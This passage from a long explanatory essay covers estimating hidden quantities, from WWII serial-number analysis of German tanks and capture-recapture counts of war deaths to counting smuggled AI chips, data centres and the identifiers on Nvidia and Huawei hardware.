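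The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39% too high, and Ruggles and Brodie do not explain why. Tank chassis showed only the year of assembly, so any monthly rate was uncertain. The estimate was still much closer than the conventional one for that month, which was eight times the true figure.

The tyre result is less exact than it looks. The estimate covers January to March 1943, but the German figure is an average for the whole year. Ruggles and Brodie considered this a fair comparison because production was steady in 1943. The estimate was also 8% too low for truck and car tyres and 8% too high for aircraft tyres, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total.

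Estimates for individual makers were usually good enough to rank them. The analysts estimated that the three main Panther factories had built 40%, 29% and 28% of the tanks made in 1944, and the actual shares were 35%, 31% and 31%. Bombing planners had to choose between factories, so the ranking could matter to them as much as the total.

Assembly dates were useful even without a production total. At one point in the war, prisoners and ground intelligence reported that the German army was short of ammunition. Every round was marked with the exact day it was assembled, so the analysts could see how long ammunition took to reach the front. A short delay would have meant troops were firing shells almost as fast as factories made them. For most types the delay was long, which suggested ample stocks, and planners dropped the ammunition industry as a bombing target. Local transport problems later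 turned out to have caused the shortages.

### Where the estimates failed

Germany built assault guns on tank chassis, and by 1942 it was making more than three times as many as the analysts estimated. Allied collectors in the field had concentrated on tanks, so the analysts had no serial numbers for many types of assault gun, and their estimate omitted those types.

A separate estimate from the serial numbers of the guns themselves contradicted the chassis-based figures at the time and later proved correct. The division knew that its assault-gun figures were doubtful, but it did not adopt the better ones and never corrected the gap in collection.

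**Flying bombs.** The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that Germany launched against London from June 1944. The analysts had too small a sample to work out the complicated system behind its final assembly numbers, so they estimated production from the serial numbers on components such as fuel controls. This worked at first. They estimated that Germany had made 13,000 bombs before the first launch against England, and documents and interviews later suggested about 12,000.

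A shortage of sheet metal then held up final assembly while other factories kept making parts. The estimate of 18,000 for June and July was roughly right for those parts but at least three times too high for finished bombs. The analysts saw that it did not fit the launch rate but could not explain why. Ruggles and Brodie thought the parts makers would eventually have cut production and exposed the mistake, but the programme ended too soon.

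**V-2 rockets.** The first V-2 estimate was based on seven rockets. It left out the separately numbered test rockets, so it missed 1,230 of the 1,900 produced by mid-September 1944. The analysts had correctly called their figure a minimum. It was also a better guide to the threat than its 65% error suggests, because rockets already used in tests could not hit London. The next four estimates, based on no more than 25 rockets, were all within 17% of the German figures, and two matched them exactly.

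**Trucks.** The estimated truck total for 1942 was 22% above the ministry's figure. But when Ruggles and Brodie compared estimates for individual plants with the plants' own records, almost none was too high. They suggested that the ministry had counted only trucks made directly for military use. If so, at least part of the 22% gap came from a difference in definition rather than an error in the estimate.

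### How far to trust the record

Ruggles and Brodie were judging their own division's work, and their summary is more favorable than the full results. They report that every large error in their chart of estimates against official data was an underestimate. However, the chart omits the flying-bomb estimate, which was far too high. They had a reason to omit it, since the ministry's V-1 statistics conflicted with reports from the assembly plants, but the omission makes large overestimates look rarer than they were.

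The comparison with conventional intelligence is also biased towards serial numbers. The conventional tank estimates in the table come from a document dated August 10, 1942. The division began its work in early 1943 and could use equipment and papers that the Allies captured after that document was written, so its figures for 1940 to 1942 were retrospective and based on more evidence. It would be fairer to compare the division's estimates with the total of about 40,000 tanks that other agencies still accepted when it finished its first tank report.

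It is also unclear which version of the tank estimates Ruggles and Brodie evaluated. The first report's estimate of 3,400 tanks for 1942 averages 283 a month, but their comparison gives 327 for August. Production may have risen during the year, or the analysts may have revised their estimate as they received more serial numbers. The later V-2 studies are better evidence of what the method could achieve in time to be useful, because the division issued them only about two weeks after the production periods they covered.

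Ruggles and Brodie write that Allied forces in Sicily captured the Panther assembled in February 1944, but the fighting there had ended in August 1943, so either the place or the assembly date must be wrong. The estimate would not be affected if only the place is wrong, but a wrong date would mean that the figure of 270 was for some other month.

Captured documents also supplied much of the evidence, including 75% of the markings in the main study of motor vehicles. The record is therefore better evidence of what analysts could do with serial numbers and many enemy documents than of what they could have done with a few pieces of equipment and no documents.

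A personal blog post, *Economic Intelligence*, raises the possibility that the 1947 paper was partly a cover story. The Allies had been reading German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine, a source known as Ultra that stayed secret until 1974. According to the post, Ultra may already have supplied precise production figures, which the statistical work then served to explain or double-check, but the post offers no evidence that it did.

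The failures make it unlikely that the serial-number analysis was purely a cover story. Analysts with precise figures would probably not have missed two-thirds of assault-gun production or overestimated the number of flying bombs threefold. Wartime records of the work also survive in the US National Archives. *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II* (Guglielmo, 2008) cites a study called "Captured German Tires" from December 1942 and a letter called "Story of the Serial Numbers Analysis" from May 1945. This evidence does not rule out that Ultra helped the analysts choose between competing estimates.

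### Later uses and a Cold War contrast

A more public test began in February 2018, when the news company Bloomberg started estimating production of Tesla's Model 3 from vehicle identification numbers, the unique codes that manufacturers assign to cars. Bloomberg collected batches of numbers that Tesla had registered with US safety regulators before production, and numbers that owners sent in or posted online. According to Bloomberg's *Model 3 Tracker Nearly Nails Tesla's Latest Production Result*, the estimate for the third quarter of 2018 was 0.4% above the 53,239 cars that Tesla reported. Wall Street analysts had expected 50,416 on average, about 5% too few.

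Bloomberg had an advantage over the wartime analysts because Tesla published its production figures. Gizmodo reported that Bloomberg aligned its two sets of numbers with those figures, which helped to correct for unused numbers. Bloomberg noted that the highest reported numbers always exceeded actual production and that Tesla did not use the numbers in perfect sequence. An analyst studying a producer that publishes nothing could not make this correction.

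Bloomberg's *Model 3 Tracker Misses Tesla’s Production Shortfall* acknowledged that a later estimate was wrong and warned that the method might stop working as Tesla sold the car in more countries. By then, deliveries had become easier to estimate without identification numbers.

Tatarevic, an outside observer, had earlier estimated Tesla's 2017 Model 3 production to within a few dozen cars of the actual total, 2,685. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Production Problems Spawn a Legion of Model 3 Stalkers* explained that Tesla had moved its unused 2017 serial numbers into 2018 production, which revealed how many it had used. The London analysts had to infer how many numbers had been used from the last two digits of tank numbers.

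Cold War analysts often had to count Soviet weapons without being able to read serial numbers. At an air display in 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same 10 Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this made it look as if there were at least 20 aircraft, and Western analysts could assume a total of up to 40. A series of overestimates of Soviet bomber production followed. US intelligence at one point expected about 800 heavy bombers in operational units by mid-1960, but CIA officials came to doubt that figure in the memo *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*. Observers could have noticed the repeats if they had been able to read a unique number on each aircraft.

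US analysts had similar trouble with Soviet tanks and guns. They usually first saw new models in parades or with Soviet troops in East Germany, sometimes years after production had begun. The T-62 tank was available in 1961, but Western observers did not see one in East Germany until 1963. In the CIA's *A Study of the Soviet Ground Forces* (1965), a panel from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency examined several ways to estimate the stock of equipment. It concluded that the evidence fitted so many different totals that publishing one would be misleading. The panel identified about 60 models that the Soviet Union had produced in quantity, but it could not estimate how many had been made of most of them.

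### Lessons for other manufactured items

Understanding how a manufacturer assigns serial numbers can improve an estimate more than collecting more of them. With 1,200 numbers from unbroken series, random sampling error in an estimate of German tank output would have been a few per cent at most, so the 39% error for June 1940 must have come mainly from something else, such as unused numbers or uncertain dates. Parts catalogues and repair records are therefore valuable even when they contain few serial numbers.

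The best part to count is one that is numbered in a single unbroken series and appears a fixed number of times in each finished product. Analysts must subtract spares and check whether some other part is holding up assembly, because the flying-bomb error came from counting only plentiful parts. If they can estimate the output of several essential parts, they can use the scarcest one to set an upper limit on finished products, after allowing for stocks left over from earlier months.

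Collectors need instructions about what to record. At first, the division received whatever markings people in the field noticed. It later issued forms with spaces for 40 to 50 groups of markings on each kind of equipment, and manuals showing where to find them. Such forms do not help if collectors ignore a whole class of equipment, so an analyst should list every model known to exist and mark those with no recorded serial numbers as unknown rather than counting them as zero.

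Averaging two estimates that disagree can hide an error. The gun numbers contradicted the assault-gun estimate, and the launch rate contradicted the flying-bomb estimate. In both cases the disagreement reflected a real error, either a missing group of items or a wrong assumption, that more serial numbers of the same kind would not have revealed.

The method also depends on how the manufacturer numbers its products. German firms numbered parts to trace faults and supply the right spares, and kept doing so after security rules made them hide their names. A manufacturer that expects outsiders to study its serial numbers can issue them out of order, though it then needs a private list to match each number to a production batch.

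## Estimating what is missing from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Analysts don't need serial numbers; they only have to recognise when two lists contain the same item. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. Human-rights researchers now use it to estimate the number of war deaths and trafficking victims.

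### Two lists

Suppose one analyst has compiled a list of 60 data centres from planning records, and another has found 40 in satellite images. Twelve sites are on both lists, so the satellite search found 12 of the 60 sites on the planning list, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all the data centres in the country, its 40 sites imply a total of 200. For lists of n₁ and n₂ items with m in common, the formula is

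N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) derives the formula from probabilities. If every item has a chance p₁ of being on the first list and an independent chance p₂ of being on the second, the expected overlap is N × p₁ × p₂. Replacing p₁ with n₁/N and p₂ with n₂/N, then solving for N, gives the formula.

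The formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. In the example, an overlap of 8 would give 300 and an overlap of 16 would give 150, so bad luck in one direction does more damage than in the other. With no overlap at all, there is no finite estimate. A correction that the statistician Douglas Chapman published in 1951 removes most of this bias:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

For the data centres this gives 61 × 41/13 − 1, or about 191, with a standard error of about 38, or 20% of the total. The error depends mainly on how many items the lists share, and roughly four times as many would halve it.

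Dulce Rubio and colleagues list four assumptions behind the formula. The total must not change between the two lists, every item must be equally easy to find, the lists must be independent, and analysts must match items correctly. If some sites close and others open between the two searches, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high for either date. Matching errors also change the estimate a lot when the overlap is small. If the analysts failed to match three of the 12 shared sites, perhaps because the planning records used a developer's name, they would estimate 267 sites instead of 200. Three false matches would lower the estimate to 160.

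### Dependent lists

The assumption that the lists are independent causes the most trouble. Suppose the satellite analyst sometimes reads planning notices to decide where to look, so that sites on the planning list are twice as likely as other sites to be on the satellite list. The satellite list contains 20% of the planning list, so it contains 10% of the other sites. The 28 sites that only the satellite analyst found are therefore 10% of 280, and the total is 60 + 280 = 340.

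Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, give the general formula. They use φ (phi) for the chance that an item on the first list is also on the second, divided by the same chance for an item that is not on the first list. Then

N = n₁ + φ × n₁ × (n₂ − m)/m

In the example, the estimated total is 60 + 140φ. A φ of 1 gives 200, a φ of 2 gives 340 and a φ of 5 gives 760. If the two analysts had divided the country between them, so that φ was 0.5, the total would be 130. There must be at least 88 sites, because that many appear on at least one list. Every total from 88 upwards fits the three observed counts equally well, so an analyst has to choose φ from knowledge of how people made the lists.

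Lists can be dependent even if their compilers never communicate, because some items are easier for everyone to find. In the earlier invented example of 100 large and 900 small shipments, suppose that customs officers and journalists, working separately, each find 60% of the large shipments and 10% of the small ones. Each list then has 60 large and 90 small shipments, and the lists share 36 large and 9 small ones. The formula gives 150 × 150/45 = 500, half the true number.

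Estimating the two sizes separately fixes this. The large shipments give 60 × 60/36 = 100 and the small ones give 90 × 90/9 = 900. Statisticians call this stratification, and it works only if the analyst knows what makes an item easy to find and has that information for every item on the lists. It cannot account for items that had no chance of appearing on either list. If another 500 shipments had travelled by a route that neither customs officers nor journalists could observe, all these estimates would be the same.

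### Three or more lists

A third list lets an analyst measure some of the dependence. The best-documented recent example comes from Gaza. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, matched names from health ministry hospital records, an online survey run by the ministry, and obituaries on social media. The lists covered deaths from injury between October 7, 2023, and June 30, 2024. Dulce Rubio and colleagues later published the number of deaths with each combination of records:

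| Hospital list | Ministry survey | Obituaries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 19,048 |
| No | Yes | No | 5,104 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,469 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1,929 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1,173 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 351 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 197 |
| No | No | No | Unknown |

The two-list formula gives about 80,000 deaths when applied to the hospital list and the survey, 52,000 for the hospital list and the obituaries, and 44,000 for the survey and the obituaries. If the lists were independent and every death had the same chance of appearing on a given list, the three results would be similar. The first figure may be high because families had less reason to report a death to the survey if a hospital had already recorded it.

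The usual way to handle such dependence is a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. One term sets the general level, each list has a term for how many items it contains, and each pair of lists has a term for how strongly they depend on each other. With a term for all three lists together, the model has eight terms, but only seven counts are known. As Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) explain in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, the same problem arises with any number of lists, because K lists produce 2ᴷ combinations and the count for items on no list is always missing. Analysts normally set the term for all the lists together to zero, an assumption called "no highest-order interaction".

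In the Gaza counts, 197 of the surveyed deaths on the hospital list had an obituary and 1,929 did not. Among surveyed deaths missing from the hospital list, 351 had an obituary and 5,104 did not. The odds of an obituary were therefore 1.485 times as high for deaths on the hospital list. The model assumes the same ratio outside the survey. There, the odds for deaths on the hospital list were 1,173 to 19,048, or 6.16%, so the odds for deaths missing from it should be 6.16%/1.485, or 4.15%. The 1,469 deaths known only from obituaries then imply about 35,400 deaths on no list, and a total of 64,700.

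The total would be 53,000 if the factor outside the survey were 1 instead of 1.485, and 77,000 if it were 2. Nobody can work out the right factor from the table, because that would require the missing count.

More lists and better software do not remove this problem. There are eight standard log-linear models for three lists and 113 for four. Analysts often choose among them, or average them, using a score such as the Akaike information criterion, which favors models that fit the observed counts with few terms. Zhang and colleagues object that a model can fit the observed counts well and still be wrong about the unobserved count. In their simulated example, the true total was 200,000 and people on one list were sometimes referred to another. No log-linear model reproduced the true pattern of dependence, and none gave an estimate between 310,000 and 860,000, even though every total in that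 range fitted the data as well as the models' own estimates. The form of the models caused this gap, but a user could easily mistake it for evidence that the total lay outside that range.

Jamaluddine and colleagues averaged several models and estimated 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. Dulce Rubio and colleagues object to the averaging because each model makes a different assumption about the lists, and at most one can be right. Their own method, which allows for age, sex and month of death and handles missing details differently, gives 59,441 deaths, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. But it still assumes no highest-order interaction, and its narrower interval does not include uncertainty about that assumption.

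### Planted items

Another approach measures the detection rate directly. The organisers of a count add a known number of items, called plants, and see how many of them the searchers find. If real items are as easy to find as the plants, then

N ≈ items counted / share of plants found − number of plants

Suppose the organisers of a street count of homeless people place 50 observers among them. The enumerators count 330 people, including 30 of the 50 observers. The detection rate is 60%, so the estimate is 330/0.6 − 50 = 500 homeless people.

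The US Census Bureau's 1990 street count used plants in five large cities. Wang, Lysy and Béliveau (2024) report in *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures* that enumerators often counted people from a distance, so the plants had to say whether they thought they had been included, and some answered "maybe". An earlier analysis got two extreme results by treating all the unsure plants first as counted and then as missed. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the unsure plants were detected at the same rate as the rest. If 27 of the 50 observers in the example said yes, 18 said no and 5 were unsure, the rate would be 27/45, which is still 60%.

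The result depends on how well the plants imitate the people or things they stand for. Observers planted on a street corner are easier to see than someone asleep in an abandoned building. If the enumerators were only half as likely to count a real homeless person as a plant, the 300 real people they counted would imply a total of 1,000, not 500.

A government could use the same idea to test a search for data centres by including areas where it already knows every site. It could also send decoy shipments of chips through customs to measure how often inspectors catch such shipments, though real smugglers, unlike the decoys, may learn to avoid inspections. Even an imperfect test would be better than what analysts have now, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, has to base its assumed detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

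### Track record on hidden populations

The best-known British use of capture-recapture was to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery, which the government's 2014 strategy put at 10,000 to 13,000. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2020) describes this estimate, which Silverman had helped to produce, as a key part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

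The estimate used six lists, and Chan and colleagues note in their 2019 preprint that two of the 15 possible pairs had no victims in common. Two lists might not overlap because victims rarely come to the attention of both organisations, because some rule keeps cases on one list off the other, or because the lists are short. Chan and colleagues calculated that chance could explain both empty overlaps in the British data. In similar Dutch data, each empty overlap had less than a one in a thousand probability of occurring by chance, so the agencies' procedures had probably kept cases apart.

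Analysts of slavery data often cannot investigate such patterns because, for confidentiality, they receive the lists under uninformative labels. An analyst who does not know what a list is has no basis for judging how it depends on the others, so the criticism by Zhang and colleagues is especially serious here, although they were writing about disease surveillance. Nobody has an independent count of victims to check the British figure against, either.

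A household survey has given the Gaza estimate a better test. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) asked 2,000 households around the end of 2024, with 9,729 members in all, what had happened to each member since the war began. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to January 5, 2025, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count for the same period was 49,090, about 35% lower. Jamaluddine and colleagues had found the official count about 41% too low for the shorter period to June 2024. Spagat and colleagues call the agreement a "rare validation", because the survey used none of the three lists.

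Both intervals are wide, however. If the official counts are taken as exact, the survey implies that they missed 23% to 43% of violent deaths, and the capture-recapture study implies 32% to 52%. Spagat and colleagues also criticised the earlier study because two of its three lists came from the ministry and the intervals from its plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Their own survey could not reach northern Gaza or Rafah, or include households in which everyone had died, so it may have undercounted too.

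Gaza was also a favourable case for the method. The three lists together named 29,271 people, nearly half the estimated total, and two of them included national identity numbers. The lists for Sudan's war were much less complete. *War-time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2025) used a public online survey, a survey passed through private networks, and social media obituaries. For Khartoum State, these sources recorded 2,718 deaths, about 4% of the estimated total of 61,202 (95% interval 22,286 to 209,151).

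In Khartoum, it was hard to tell which records referred to the same person, because many were incomplete and names such as Mohamed and Ahmed are very common. The researchers scored each possible match from 1 to 5, estimated the probability that each score meant a true match, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different random matches. They also discarded any model that estimated more than 100 times as many unlisted deaths as listed ones, a limit they describe as arbitrary. The limit excluded the model with terms for all three pairs of lists, the type that gives 64,700 for Gaza.

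In Kosovo, researchers could later check statistical estimates against a nearly complete list of names. ABA CEELI (2000), a programme of the American Bar Association, combined records from several organisations and estimated that more than 10,000 Kosovar Albanians were killed between March and June 1999. The Humanitarian Law Center in Belgrade then spent years documenting the dead individually in its *Kosovo Memory Book*. *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (Ball and Krüger, 2014) compared the book's database with ten others and concluded that it was probably missing at most a few tens of deaths.

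Ball and Krüger worked for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which reports that its researchers used the database to validate the group's own estimates. *A Triumph of Remembering* (Spagat, 2014), an outside review, compares the database with two sets of estimates that used entirely different data and methods. The Memory Book's total of 13,517 deaths for the whole war is consistent with the estimate of just over 10,000, but this is only a loose check because the total covers all ethnic groups and a longer period.

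### A test on smuggled AI chips

Epoch AI's smuggling study contains two tables that look suitable for capture-recapture. One lists 12 cases of diversion, in which chips allegedly left the legal supply chain for China. The other covers resale inside China and has six separate entries with quantities. Five cases are in both tables. The formula gives 12 × 6/5, or about 14 cases in all, and Chapman's correction also gives about 14. The tables contain 13 different cases, so investigators would seem to have missed only one.

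That cannot be right, because the same study cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and a New York Times article that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. A distributor is not a smuggling case, but 14 cases seem too few to have supplied so many sellers, especially when one of them involved a student who carried only six chips.

The estimate fails because the two tables are not independent. Both draw on the same indictments and press reports, and Epoch AI deliberately puts a case in both if the evidence covers both diversion and resale. If a reporter interviews one broker about where he got his chips and whom he sold them to, that single report creates an entry in each table. In the fish example, this is like counting a marked fish in the second catch without ever putting it back in the water.

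Without the five double entries, the tables have seven diversion cases and one resale entry, a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion in sales during the 2025 ban on the H20. Some of those chips may have come from one of the seven diversion cases, the alleged scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, but Epoch AI could not establish how much the two overlap. The formula gives a total of seven if they count as the same case, and no answer if they don't, because the overlap is then zero.

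Researchers studying deaths in Sudan's 2019 protests faced a milder form of the problem. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges that two of its lists drew on social media, so the researchers could not fully establish that the lists were independent. Those lists at least had different compilers, whereas Epoch AI built its tables itself to organise evidence for a simulation, and never presented them as independent samples.

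### Counting cases is not counting chips

Even a correct count of smuggling cases would be little help in estimating the number of chips, because cases vary so much in size. In Epoch AI's diversion table, the Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and the case of Singapore-based Megaspeed for about 111,000. Together they make up 89% of the table's total of about 282,000. The average case is about 23,500 H100e, but the median is only 2,200. One missing case could therefore add more than 100,000 H100e to the total, or only two, as in the case of the student's six chips.

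Because large cases are easier to find, a set of lists usually covers a larger share of the chips than of the cases. In the invented example of 1,000 shipments, the customs officers and journalists together find 255, or about 26%. Those 255 include 84 of the 100 large shipments and carry 64% of the chips. An analyst who assumed that the lists covered 26% of the chips would estimate a total of about 363,000 chips, when the true total is 145,000.

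Applying the formula to individual chips does not solve this, because the interval would be far too narrow. An indictment that reveals 80,000 chips is one discovery, not 80,000 independent ones, just as serial numbers from one shipment do not count as separate sightings.

In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) show a better way to handle items of very different sizes. They estimated the number of fatal incidents at sea together with the number of deaths in each, and let the chance that an incident was reported depend on how many people died in it. They estimate that their records from 2014 to 2025, which contain 1,562 incidents and 25,712 deaths, include 60% to 71% of all incidents but 66% to 85% of all deaths, because small incidents more often go unreported.

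Zens and Sigman's lists, like Epoch AI's tables, came from a single database, in their case the Missing Migrants Project. They divided its sources into four groups: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. They allowed for dependence between the groups, since news articles often repeat official statements, but they had to assume that the database recorded every type of source that had reported an incident. If its staff stopped looking once they had one good source, the overlaps would be too small and the estimate too high. An analyst who divided smuggling cases into those known from court records and those known from the press would face the same problem, with 13 cases instead of the 1,562 incidents Zens and Sigman had.

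### Lists that would work for AI

Data centres are a more promising subject than smuggling because they stay in one place, so analysts can match sites by their coordinates even if the names differ. To be useful, the two lists would need to come from teams that had not seen each other's results, such as one searching satellite images and another working from electricity-grid records. Both teams would need to use the same date and the same minimum size, and record each site's capacity so analysts could treat large and small sites separately. The lists would also need enough sites in common, preferably dozens.

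The most reliable design would make one of the lists a random sample. If every site has the same chance of being on that list, whether or not it is on the other, the formula works even when the other list is heavily biased towards famous sites. Suppose an existing list has 60 data centres, and analysts search randomly chosen map squares for every data centre in them. If they find 40, of which 12 are on the existing list, that list covers about 30% of all sites, and the total is about 200. These are the same figures as in the first example, but here the random search makes the lists independent, so analysts don't have to assume it. The search would still miss any data centre that looks like an ordinary warehouse or occupies part of a shared building.

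Lists of AI models are harder to use. Most public lists draw on the same company announcements and published papers, so they are strongly dependent. A model may also have one name during development and another at release, which would hide matches. A model that a company uses only internally has almost no chance of appearing on any such list, so the estimated total would not include it. Leaked internal records might include unreleased models, but the overlap between two leaks would be useful only if they came from separate sources and covered the same companies.

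No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of AI chips, data centres or models. Researchers have checked their lists in other ways. *Compute at Scale (2023)* added up the data centres that large technology companies reported and compared the result with global electricity use. It estimated 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, with a 70% interval of 110 to 225. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* compared its dataset with estimates of total chip production, companies' chip stocks and China's computing power.

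That study also checked what fraction of the largest publicly known AI models had probably been trained on a machine in its dataset. This resembles capture-recapture, because it uses one list to measure the coverage of another. But a company that publicises a large model is more likely to publicise the machine that trained it, so the fraction probably overstates the share of machines the dataset covers.

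## Identifiers on AI chips, and what happens when they are disguised

An AI server carries several kinds of identifiers, which analysts could in principle use as the London division used tyre and gearbox numbers. Whether this would work depends on how manufacturers assign the identifiers and who can see them.

### Identifiers on an AI server

The easiest identifier to read is the serial number of the board that holds the chip. According to Nvidia's *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023), every Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, such as the H100) has a sticker with the number and a barcode. An administrator can also get the number without opening the server, using the chip's driver software or often the server's built-in management computer.

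Nvidia does not appear to have published the format of these numbers for its data-centre boards, but it has for its Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and cameras. Its *Jetson Xavier NX Series Product Marking Specification* (2022) describes a 13-digit serial number. Three digits identify the contract manufacturer, two give the week, two give the year, and the last six rise by one for each unit built that week.

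Data-centre boards may use the same format. The 2023 guide contains six different 13-digit examples, and in all six the digits in the week and year positions give a plausible date between 2019 and 2022, which would be very unlikely by chance. However, one of them gives week 17 of 2019, while Nvidia lists its production date as April 2021. The guide gives that number to both a GPU and the larger board it plugs into, so Nvidia may have made it up as an illustration.

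Even if the format is the same, the last six digits may not be a count of AI chips. The example for an H100 ends in 210000 and would date from mid-2022, before Nvidia sold the chip in volume. Nvidia cannot have built 210,000 H100s in one week at that time. Either the number is invented, the count includes other products, or the count does not start at 1.

A count that restarts every week also requires a larger sample. Suppose a factory works 50 weeks a year and builds the same number of boards each week. One random serial number from each week gives an estimate of the year's total with a standard error of about 8%, compared with 2% for 50 serial numbers from a single series. But 50 random sightings would miss about 18 of the weeks, and the analyst would have to estimate output in those weeks from the others. The advantage is that each serial number shows when the factory made the board, so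 the analyst doesn't have to decipher a date code.

Server chassis and motherboards have their own serial numbers. *HOWTO CHECK PRODUCTION DATE VIA SERIAL NUMBER*, a customer guide from the Taiwanese server maker MiTAC Computing, describes several formats that combine a factory code, the year, the week and a "sequential production number". The serial number LD3251900019 belongs to a server from week 19 of 2025 with the production number 00019. Some motherboard numbers end in combinations such as 05G, and MiTAC does not explain how the letters fit into the count. Many AI servers hold eight chips, so a count of servers could give a count of chips. But the guide covers servers sold without processors, and a buyer may install something other than eight AI chips.

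Nvidia also gives each chip a UUID, a long permanent code that only software can read. Nvidia's *Device Queries*, part of the manual for its management software, says that the UUID matches nothing printed on the board, whereas the serial number reported by the software should match the tag. Nvidia describes UUIDs as unique but doesn't say they are sequential, so an analyst can't assume that they follow the order of production. Gaming cards, which some Chinese buyers use for AI, may have only the UUID. In the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a user who checked software output posted by other people found no serial numbers for Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards.

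Some hardware also contains a certificate, a digital document that the manufacturer signs to confirm the device's identity. Nvidia writes one into write-protected memory when it makes its ConnectX-9 network adapters, and the adapter returns it on request, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. For the switch trays that connect chips in a rack, Nvidia uses separate certifying entities for each manufacturing facility, so a certificate might reveal where a device was made. GPUs can also sign evidence about themselves, and Intel's *GPU attestation* describes how Nvidia's online service verifies it. Reading any of these certificates requires access to a running machine.

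Network adapters have addresses as well as serial numbers. Nvidia's *Finding the GUID/MAC and Serial Number on the Adapter Card* shows labels with a MAC address for Ethernet or a GUID for InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters. Other machines on the same local network can usually see these addresses, but the addresses aren't normally sent over the internet. One device can also use several addresses, so an analyst who counted each address as a device would overcount. Jetson Orin modules, for example, give their network connections successive addresses, according to Nvidia's *Jetson EEPROM Layout*. Nvidia does not appear to have published the order in which it assigns addresses to devices.

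Chip and memory makers usually mark their packages with date and lot codes. All chips in a batch share one lot code, so the code can help date a chip, but it can help count chips only if the analyst knows the batch size. Repairers and teardown laboratories are the most likely to see these codes, because a cooler often covers them. Nvidia's guides to board serial numbers do not explain what the numbers mean. In *Jetson Orin Nano Assembly Test and Packaging Locations*, a customer asked whether a Jetson module's serial number could show where two of its smaller chips had been assembled, and the reply was that no published resource links the serial number to those locations.

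### Teardowns of Huawei's Ascend chips

Even without a serial number, a laboratory can sometimes take a chip apart and work out who made the die, the piece of silicon inside, from how the die is built. In 2024 TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, traced the dies in a Huawei Ascend 910B to TSMC in Taiwan. Many analysts had assumed that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the dies for the 910B.

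The teardown did not show how Huawei had obtained them, and Huawei and TSMC both maintained that they had not done business since September 2020. heise online's *Surprise* listed three possibilities. Huawei could be using old stock, TSMC could still be supplying it directly or through a third party, or SMIC could have copied TSMC's technology more closely than anyone expected. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the second explanation, reporting that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

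TechInsights then examined the newer Ascend 910C, which contains two 910B dies. In multiple samples, it again found TSMC dies, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis adds that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies.

How much this proves depends on the number of chips, which SemiAnalysis does not give. If n randomly chosen chips all have TSMC dies, the 95% upper limit on the share with dies from elsewhere is

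1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every chip in a random sample has a TSMC die, the 95% upper limit on the share with SMIC dies is 45% for five chips, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. A few teardowns can therefore show that Huawei used many TSMC dies, but they cannot rule out a substantial minority from SMIC.

The chips were also not a random sample, because laboratories can only take apart chips that have already reached somebody willing to sell or hand them over. TSMC said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg that the dies in the 910C appeared to be the kind TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product, and that it had since stopped making and shipping them. If Huawei used up its TSMC dies first and switched to SMIC later, early samples would all contain TSMC dies, whatever the eventual mix.

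### Where analysts could find serial numbers

Resale advertisements are the most accessible source. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and many photographs of supposedly smuggled goods (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). Such a photograph could supply a serial number if the label is legible. But sellers can hide the label, reuse an old picture or advertise chips they do not have. The sample would also include only chips that someone wants to sell, so it would miss those that a large company keeps in its own data centre.

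Court exhibits are more reliable about where the hardware was and who handled it, but their serial numbers probably come from a few large shipments, so hundreds of them may amount to only a few independent sightings. A teardown can reveal a great deal about one chip, including codes that nobody else sees, but there are very few teardowns.

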